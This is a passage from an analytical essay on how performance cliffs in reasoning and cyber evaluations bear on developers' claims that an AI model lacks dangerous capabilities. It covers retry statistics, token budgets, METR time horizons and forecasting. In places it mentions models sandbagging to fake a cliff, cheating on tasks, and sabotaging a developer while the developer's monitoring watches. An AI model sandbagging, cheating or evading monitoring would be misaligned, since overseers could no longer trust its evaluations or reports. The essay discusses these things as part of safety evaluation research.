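With voting, GPT-5.2 always failed at 15 checkers a side, nearly always succeeded at 16 and failed again at 17. A tester who stopped at 15 would have reported a clean cliff and missed the success at 16. The system's success depended less on a puzzle's length than on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model usually got wrong.

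Lookahead helps because a model that gets a hard move wrong when it comes first may get it right when it reaches that move from an earlier position. It also uses many more tokens. For o4-mini at 13 checkers a side, lookahead raised the average from about 1.5 million tokens per puzzle to 7 million. For GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers a side, the first replies often all gave the same wrong answer, so *LEAD* collected 70 replies per move instead of 17, and the total rose from about 2 million tokens to 44 million.

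The hard moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard. Voting across several models might therefore correct moves that one model consistently gets wrong.

### Limits of the model and limits of the set-up

Most of the cliffs in this literature describe bare models, which answer in one go with no code and no outside record of their progress. *LongCoT*, a recent example, has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can manage each step on its own, but a full solution takes tens or hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* isolates length more strictly by keeping a task's content the same while increasing the number of steps from 5 to 50.

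Single-answer results measure how long a model can work unaided, but they don't set a limit on a system that contains the model. GPT-4.1 mini completed a million Hanoi moves inside such a system. This doesn't mean the model could write out all the moves in a single answer, and its failure to do so would not be evidence against the system's ability.

When a new set-up moves a collapse point, it matters whether the model or the people running the test supplied what had been missing. On the circuit task, the models wrote and corrected their own programs, so anyone who gave them a code interpreter would get much the same result. In the million-move experiment, people divided the task into single moves and put the strategy in the prompt. Models suggest that strategy more often than any other, but the division into moves was a real contribution. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models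 divide up tasks themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. The bare model's limit may still be the one that matters for a task that nobody knows how to break into small, reliable steps.

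## Judging a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Whether a failure comes from the model or the set-up matters for safety when a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies with dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A performance cliff can look like strong evidence that a model is below such a threshold, since the dangerous version of a task may be far larger than any version the model can solve.

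### What the safety policies accept as evidence

Google gives a finding of inability the most direct role. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for automating machine-learning research. The April version added lower "tracked" levels for some of these risks. If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels, that finding alone is enough for Google to deem the model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

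The assessment relies on early warning evaluations, which test specific threat scenarios and estimate how close a model is to a critical level. For each critical level, Google also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how near the critical level is and plans a response. If the model still seems far away, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the first threshold was too cautious, but raising it is only reassuring if outsiders can see the reasons.

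The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. The research threshold is the most precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

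Anthropic doesn't fix in advance which evaluations determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. While the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, that argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Anthropic recommends these standards to the whole industry and does not promise to meet all of them alone.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A forum post from that time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations.

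In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It reached that conclusion after a few days of internal tests and on the advice of experts. It was enough that the tests no longer ruled out those capabilities, even if they didn't prove that Astra had them. Under that standard of proof, a developer who wants to rely on a performance cliff has to show that the cliff rules out a dangerous capability.

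### How much can rest on inability

In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage. The argument, published that August in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is based on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether safeguards would stop them from doing damage.

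In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

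Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 30% chance of trying if it could, and a 50% chance of then getting past the safeguards. The chance of catastrophe is 0.3%. If the next model is 80% likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 12%, forty times as high. An argument that rests on inability therefore has to be made again for every stronger model. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its case that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

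The October review was light. The team worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the team changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

METR's reviews of the threat from automated research show how inability claims became harder to check during 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little such risk, but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the autonomy tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too close to the top for them to show a limit. Anthropic's claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on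 the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. The absence of reports is evidence about a great many users, but it is weak evidence about people who would keep a success secret.

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate multi-week research projects, partly because its results looked like normal progress from earlier models. By November, with much more access to internal data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. It added that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

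### What a cliff has to show

Fixed tests are running out of hard tasks, so puzzles that testers can always make harder are attractive. But a score that falls to zero as the puzzles get harder supports a claim of inability only under certain conditions, and the usual puzzle experiments meet few of them.

The instances at and beyond the cliff must be solvable, and a reference solution should prove it. An impossible instance does more harm in a safety test than in the Apple experiment, because a dangerous model that scores zero on it can be mistaken for a harmless one. A broken test environment can cause the same mistake.

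Evaluators have to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the people the developer is worried about could. Google writes that its evaluations must be conservative because other actors may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. Evaluators also need to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the capability and a misuser may find a way around it. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could also produce what looks like a cliff by solving the small instances and failing the large ones.

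Evaluators must test the model with the tools a misuser would have. Almost any misuser can give a model a code interpreter, and Sol 5.6 went from 3% to 100% on the circuit task at depth 127 when it could run code. Google tries to account for this by adding the software, computing power and other aids that people are likely to combine with the model. A developer who leaves a tool out must explain why a misuser would not have it.

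Finally, the developer has to state the number of attempts and leave a margin between the collapse point and the threshold. The margin needs to be larger than it looks on a plot. Suppose a model completes 20 steps in a row half the time, and the threat takes 100 steps. With a constant error rate, the model succeeds with probability 2^(−100/20), or about 3%. This looks like almost zero on an accuracy curve, but the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 47%.

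If errors are independent, the threat would have to be about 11 times as long as the model's 50% horizon to bring that chance down to 1%. Under Raju and Netrapalli's formula with q = 2, which has a long tail of rare successes, it would have to be 37 times as long. Twenty-five failures are not enough to distinguish the two curves, so a cautious developer should plan for the longer tail. Both multiples also require steps in the puzzle to be comparable to steps in the threat, and a Hanoi move does not measure progress in a cyberattack.

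### Twenty-five failures and twenty attempts

A model that fails 25 times out of 25 may still have a success rate of up to 11% per attempt, by the usual 95% bound. A misuser who can make 20 independent attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 91%

when the rate is carried through unrounded. In general, n failures give a bound at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The chance that m attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^m = 0.05^(m/n), so the bound on the misuser's overall success is

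1 − 0.05^(m/n)

| Failures in the test, with no success | Bound for 20 attempts | Bound for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 45% | 95% |
| 300 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,200 | 5% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 10% |

If the tester and the misuser make the same number of attempts, the bound is always 95%, which rules out almost nothing. To lower the bound to 5%, the tester needs about 58 failures for every attempt the misuser will make.

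These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates. Failing all 25 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of zero, but a model with a 5% success rate would also fail 25 times in a row in 28% of tests. Someone trying to misuse that model would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

However, attempts are often not independent. An average of 11% could mean that the model has an 11% chance of solving every task, or that it always solves one task in nine and never solves the others. In the second case, repeating a failed task is useless, and someone misusing the model for a single goal has an 11% chance of success however many times they try. Testers can tell the two cases apart by running the model many times on each of several tasks and reporting a success rate for each.

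Dependence between attempts can also help the misuser. In most tests every attempt starts afresh, but a person can read a failed attempt, correct the plan and try again. With a constant success rate of 2%, twenty attempts give a 33% chance of at least one success. If the misuser learns enough from each failure to raise the success rate of the next attempt by one percentage point, the chance is 92%. Testers can cover this case by letting a skilled person work with the model between attempts.

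The cost of a failure matters just as much. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to discovery with probability d, which ends the campaign. Every attempt then has three possible results: success, discovery, or another try. With no other limit on attempts, the chance of success before discovery is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 11%, this gives a 38% chance of success if one failure in five leads to discovery, and 20% if half do. If every failure does, the misuser gets only one attempt and the chance is 11%. So the same 25 failures are better evidence against a threat that has to work the first time than against one that somebody can retry in private.

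A model sabotaging its own developer is closer to the first kind, because the company can watch what it does. But then the claim that the model is incapable depends on the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its Risk Report. Someone who misuses a copy of the model on private computers faces no such monitoring and can discard failed attempts unseen.

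### Token budgets in cyber tests

Evaluators can let a model put in more effort by allowing more attempts or longer ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular measured the effect of longer attempts in tests of cyber ability. In many earlier evaluations, extra tokens had made little difference because models lost track of their work or could not recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this changed with models released from about November 2025, which productively used token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

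AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a tool that condensed the history so that the model could keep working. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

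In that illustration, the score rises by about 5.4 points with each doubling of tokens. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at roughly 650 million tokens. Whether it crossed a 50% threshold would then depend on a token limit that the tester chose because of cost.

Several short attempts can be more likely to succeed than one long attempt using the same number of tokens. Fifty million tokens are enough for 25 attempts of 2 million each. At a 5% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 72%, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. The 72% figure holds only if the attempts are independent and the 5% rate applies to the task in question. Short attempts may never solve the tasks that no model solved with a smaller budget, so a tester has to try both approaches to find out what a misuser could achieve.

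An attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, the 1,200 attempts needed for a 5% bound over 20 tries would cost about $12,000 for one task. A developer can afford that for a few well-chosen tasks, but not for hundreds.

AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. It also mentions results from METR suggesting that some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way. In July, AISI published tests with large budgets in software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare, and found that fixed budgets can understate ability there too. The gains were uneven, and on a medical benchmark all the models levelled off within the standard budget. According to The Decoder, extra computation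 helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

The same study found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows as a power law with the time a human expert would take. A fixed token budget will therefore cause a cliff by itself once the tasks get long enough, much as the token limit would in Tower of Hanoi. A tester can check for this by plotting success against budget at each difficulty. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the zero on the accuracy curve reflects the budget rather than the limit of the model's ability.

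Longer simulations show the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two closed practice networks, called cyber ranges, one with 32 steps and the other with 7. Progress rose with the logarithm of the computation used, without a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

Later, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and the 7-step range in 3 of 10, AISI reported. No model had completed the 7-step range before. Models thus completed the range with more steps first, which shows that step counts aren't a common scale of difficulty across ranges, just as they aren't across puzzles. AISI also stresses that the improvement came from a later version of the same model, not a new release, so a claim of inability should name the exact version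 tested. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, though, since even ten failures in ten attempts would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Whether one success is enough depends on the threat. Someone who needs one working result can discard the failures, but a model that has to act unnoticed for weeks may need to get almost everything right. Evaluators use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for the first case and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for the second.

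In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the gap between how often models succeed at least once on a family of related prompts and how often they succeed consistently. They gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, in families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, this gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

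The exam exaggerates how often models fail on simple tasks. The team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models on a selection panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more thinking helped much less than it did with text. Still, in these families the models had the ability but did not use it every time. For safety claims, this means that even repeated failure is poor evidence that the ability is missing, however common such failures are.

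The same distinction moves a cliff. Take a model that makes one error per thousand moves in Tower of Hanoi, with independent errors:

| Disks | All of 4 attempts succeed | A single attempt succeeds | At least 1 of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 36% | 77% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 13% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 36% | almost 100% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 13% | 94% |
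| 12 | almost 0% | 2% | 28% |

The collapse point lies between seven and eight disks if the model must succeed every time, between nine and ten for a single attempt, and between eleven and twelve if one success in 20 is enough. Most published curves show single attempts. If a misuse threat allows retries, the cliff on these curves comes too early and the model looks safer than it is. If the threat requires flawless work, a single-attempt curve overstates the danger.

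### Where the physics analogy stops

Evaluators can rule out few real threats on the grounds that the task is too hard for any model. Random k-SAT has a known region of hard instances, and if a dangerous task lay in a similar region, its difficulty would protect against any model, however well they elicited its capabilities.

The theory describes typical instances, but a misuser doesn't have to pick a typical one. If 1% of possible targets are easy and the rest are out of the model's reach, a tester who draws 25 at random will see no easy ones 78% of the time and report a success rate of zero. A misuser who can look through 500 targets has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one easy one. To rule out a dangerous capability, testers should therefore look for the easiest instances that would still cause serious harm, rather than average over a random sample.

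Real tasks also have more structure than random formulas, whose clauses are chosen independently. People design networks, laboratories and software from standard parts, with manuals and known weaknesses. Even for formulas that engineers generate from actual designs, the ratio of clauses to variables is a poor predictor of difficulty, because solvers exploit the regularities. For most dangerous tasks, there is no such ratio. Nobody knows how to count the constraints and variables in a research project, so nobody can say how far it is from a threshold.

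Mathematical barriers such as the overlap gap property rule out only certain classes of algorithm, and a language model that can run code isn't limited to those classes. For example, it could solve random XORSAT by calling Gaussian elimination. A barrier would apply to the whole system only if it covered every method the system could call, and the proofs don't cover them all.

The analogy with puzzles does help when part of a threat is a well-defined computation, because testers can run the best known solvers on it. If those solvers also fail, the claim that the model lacks the capability is based on the difficulty of the problem itself. The release of a new model doesn't invalidate that claim, though the discovery of a better algorithm might.

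### Scalable families as early warnings

A scalable task family is better for showing that a model is approaching a dangerous threshold than for proving that it is far from one. Suppose a dangerous task takes 400 steps, and the task length at which a model succeeds half the time grows from 20 steps to 40. With a constant error rate per step, its chance of completing the whole task rises from about one in a million to one in a thousand. A test of 25 attempts at the full task will almost certainly score zero both times, but tests on shorter versions would show that the collapse point has doubled.

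A family of scalable puzzles also can't run out of hard instances the way METR's software tasks did with Mythos 5. It suits Google's alert thresholds because a collapse point lets evaluators measure the safety buffer. Anthropic, too, writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible.

A curve can also make safety claims more precise. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for outsiders to form their own view. Another team can check a claim such as "The model completed none of 1,200 attempts at 40 steps, with these tools and this budget."

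The main objection to using puzzle results as evidence here is that nobody has shown that a puzzle's difficulty parameter tracks a dangerous ability. METR saw that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and, in open-ended research, concentrated on the wrong measures of success. Adding disks or clauses to a puzzle does not test for either fault. A model could improve greatly in both respects while its Tower of Hanoi curve stayed the same, or a developer could shift the curve by training the model on puzzles without making it more dangerous.

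Tools make the problem worse. A code interpreter makes most of the classic puzzles trivial, so their cliffs disappear and can't serve as warnings. Testing without one preserves the cliffs, but misusers wouldn't be limited to a model without tools. Progress may also be too fast for the buffer. OpenAI needed only a few days of testing to conclude that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and tests run every few months could miss the whole approach to a threshold.

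Developers can partly answer these objections by building the task family from the threat itself, such as cyber ranges with an adjustable number of stages, and testing it on older models first. If the collapse point rose well before any model completed the full range, developers would have had a warning. If models went from failing to finishing the range while the collapse point barely moved, developers have no reason to be reassured when it stays flat for newer models.

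## Forecasting the next model from a scaled task family

A warning is most useful before the next model exists, so evaluators also want to predict how far its collapse point will move. Many forecasts instead track the score on a fixed test, which works badly when accuracy has a cliff because the score stays near zero, jumps, and then has little room left to rise.

Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per move as the one before. On Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, independent errors would give these scores:

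| Model | Errors per move | 50% horizon | Score at ten disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 moves | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 138 moves | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 277 moves | 8% |
| 4 | 0.125% | 554 moves | 28% |
| 5 | 0.063% | 1,109 moves | 53% |
| 6 | 0.031% | 2,218 moves | 73% |
| 7 | 0.016% | 4,436 moves | 85% |

The horizon doubles with each model, but nobody could tell that from the early scores. A tester who made 25 attempts per model would probably record no successes for the first two, and a forecaster who saw only those zeros would have no reason to expect 53% three models later. Extending the rise from 28% to 53% in a straight line also fails, because it predicts 78% for the next model and an impossible 103% for the one after.

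Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by testing each model at sizes near its own collapse point and plotting how that point moves. This takes more attempts than they might expect. With 25 attempts, a true success rate of 50% can easily come out as 30% or 70%. If the error rate is constant, the estimated horizon would then be 0.58 or 1.94 times the true one, so a tester could miss a doubling or see one that didn't happen. With 400 attempts, the estimate is accurate to about 15% either way.

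### Errors, search and the choice of axis

How fast the collapse point moves depends on what limits the model and on which number the forecaster plots. Take a model limited by errors in execution, and suppose developers cut its error rate tenfold twice. If the same rates applied to two of the Apple puzzles, the largest sizes within the 50% horizon would be:

| Errors per step | 50% horizon | Tower of Hanoi | Checker Jumping |
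|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 6 disks | 7 checkers a side |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 9 disks | 25 checkers a side |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 12 disks | 82 checkers a side |

Each model solves puzzles with three more disks than the last. Because each extra disk doubles the work, this steady gain in disks is exponential growth when measured in steps.

The pattern is different if a model solves random constraint problems by a search whose computing time grows as 2^(n/20), where n is the number of variables. Ten times the computing power then adds 20 × log₂ 10, or about 66 variables, however many the model could handle before. Starting from 400, the limit rises to 466, 533 and 599. Each step multiplies the number of possible assignments by 10^20, but the percentage gains shrink from 17% to 14% to 12%, so progress seems to be running out.

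A forecaster should therefore plot the logarithm of the horizon when slips in execution are the limit, and the number of variables against the logarithm of computing power when search is the limit. With only three or four models, either plot may look straight, but changing the token budget for a single model helps to tell the two limits apart. If search is the limit, each tenfold increase in the budget should add about the same number of variables, whereas extra tokens reduce slips in execution only when the model uses them to check its work.

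Neither trend holds if a new algorithm changes how fast the search grows with the number of variables. If the algorithm reduces the search from 2^(n/20) steps to 2^(n/40), the computing power that was enough for 400 variables is enough for 800. Reaching 800 with the old algorithm would take about a million times as much computing power. By contrast, an algorithm that is ten times faster at every size adds the same 66 variables as a tenfold increase in computing power, and the old trend continues.

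Tools can have just as large an effect, as when a code interpreter removed the collapse in the circuit task. Another example is TravelPlanner, a test of ordinary planning in which an itinerary must satisfy many conditions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of its plans. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and adding external programs that check and criticise the plans raised it to about 65%. That last increase would have been hard to forecast from the models' own progress.

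Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, conclude that the software around a model often limits task length more than the model does. A forecaster who wants to extrapolate the model's progress should therefore keep that software fixed and forecast separately what better software might add. The survey leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

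### METR's time horizon

Disk and variable counts measure difficulty only within their own puzzles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs, so that models can be compared on varied work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete the tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

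The current version of the original suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable times, so an expert estimated them. Models attempt each task several times, and METR fits the results with a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time:

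P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. The task length for any other success rate p is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as tasks become 81 times as long, which is much more gradual than the cliffs on puzzles.

One reason is that the tasks are different jobs rather than one job at different lengths. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, another third never, and the rest sometimes. So an average success rate of 50% does not mean that a second attempt at a failed task has an even chance of succeeding.

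Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. When METR (2026) revised the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but growth in recent years was much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

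By March, the best estimate was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. After adding a version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Growth was therefore tenfold a year, and the slowdown had not arrived. However, most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

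### Why the horizon is imprecise

Seemingly small choices can change these figures a lot. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts a very high success rate on short tasks, so a few failures there flatten its slope and push the 50% point towards longer tasks.

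The suite also had few long tasks. Without the publicly available ones, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed a handful of optimisation problems on which it did very well. Barry judged the choice of tasks to be the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Human times are also noisy, with about 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three of a task's "true" length and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

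Scoring rules can matter even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. A forecast that doesn't specify how to treat cheating could be right under one rule and wrong by a factor of about 24 under the other.

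Equal multiples of human completion time don't add equal difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then grew steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If earlier models progressed quickly through the flat stretch, a forecaster who extends that trend will expect too much from the next model.

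The horizon may not apply outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

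Part of the gap comes from Naam's method, which converts scores from other benchmarks into METR horizons instead of using METR tests of the same models. But a 30-fold gap is larger than the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The trend is good evidence about self-contained tasks with checkable answers, but not about how long a job one can give a model at work. One of the original authors made a similar complaint in January, writing for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

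### A half-life for AI agents

Many uses need far better odds than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate them. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its success rate falls exponentially:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the p^L formula with minutes in place of steps, and h acts as a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on a two-hour task 25% of the time. The horizon for a success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. Higher reliability therefore costs a fixed number of doublings, which the trend turns into a waiting time:

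| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 66 months | 34 months |

A model with a 40-hour horizon could handle 13-hour tasks at 80% reliability, but only 35-minute tasks at 99%.

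Ord's formula fitted the original data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicted that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR measured 0.25, a difference within the margin of error. The two curves differ mainly on long tasks. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 0.1%, while METR's curve with β = 1 gives 9%.

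Ord's formula fits Opus 4.6 less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours from the model's 12-hour horizon, but METR's fit gave little more than one. The failures on very short tasks explain much of the difference. In Barry's version without them, the formula predicts just under three hours and the fit gives a little over two.

Those failures also limit the formula's usefulness at very high reliability. If a model fails one task in 50 for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading the instructions, it has no 99% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

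### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Later analyses fitted a more flexible formula in which the failure rate can change. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton found that the rate seemed to fall as tasks went on, and more so for people than for AI agents. Ord accepted this in February, writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". If the rate falls, success on long tasks would be more likely than the half-life implies.

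Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose a model's half-life is one hour on half the tasks and nine hours on the others. It fails 29% of one-hour tasks. At eight hours, almost all its successes are on tasks with the nine-hour half-life, so it loses only 8% of them when the length increases to nine hours. The failure rate per hour seems to fall steeply as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

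Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two successes on one task are as likely as one success on a similar task twice as long. The curve for "both runs succeed" should then fall to 50% at half the usual horizon. If the failure rate falls during a task, the curve should fall to 50% at less than half the usual horizon, and if the rate rises, at more than half. This assumes that the runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones.

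METR's records show no sign of a falling failure rate. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one run. With a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter. In Zhao's own tests, no model showed a clearly falling rate, and all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release showed signs of a rising one. In the second release, the result depended on the choice of tasks. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

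Even a clear rise could have two causes. Errors may build up during a task, as Raju and Netrapalli propose for single answers, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for the model. METR's data can't distinguish between these causes because each task has only one length. Zhao suggests running models on the same task at several lengths, which a scalable task family allows.

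### Laying the curves on top of one another

Forecasting is much easier if every model has the same accuracy curve apart from its position. Physicists test for this kind of regularity with finite-size scaling, by rescaling the density so that the curves for random formulas of different sizes coincide. A tester can do something similar with models:

1. Estimate each model's collapse point H from the middle of its accuracy curve.
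2. Divide every task length L by that model's H.
3. Plot all the success rates against L/H, with their margins of error.

If the curves coincide, the forecaster only has to predict H and can read the other success rates off the shared curve. For instance, with a constant error rate, models with 20-step and 200-step horizons should both succeed 71% of the time at half their horizons, or 10 and 100 steps respectively. Raju and Netrapalli's curves also coincide after rescaling, but only if the models have the same q.

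Coinciding curves are evidence that the models fail in similar proportions. They don't indicate a phase transition, because the drop in performance moves to longer tasks without getting sharper. They also don't show how fast H will grow.

METR's data allow an informal version of this test. If curves only shift on a logarithmic axis, the 50% and 80% horizons must grow at the same rate, and Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 and 213 days. Barry found that a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted their results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this, and improved the predictions further by giving all the models one flexible shape. Both results favour a shared curve but don't prove that there is one, because a shared slope can also predict better when there is too little data to estimate 26 slopes well.

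How the curves fail to coincide is often informative:

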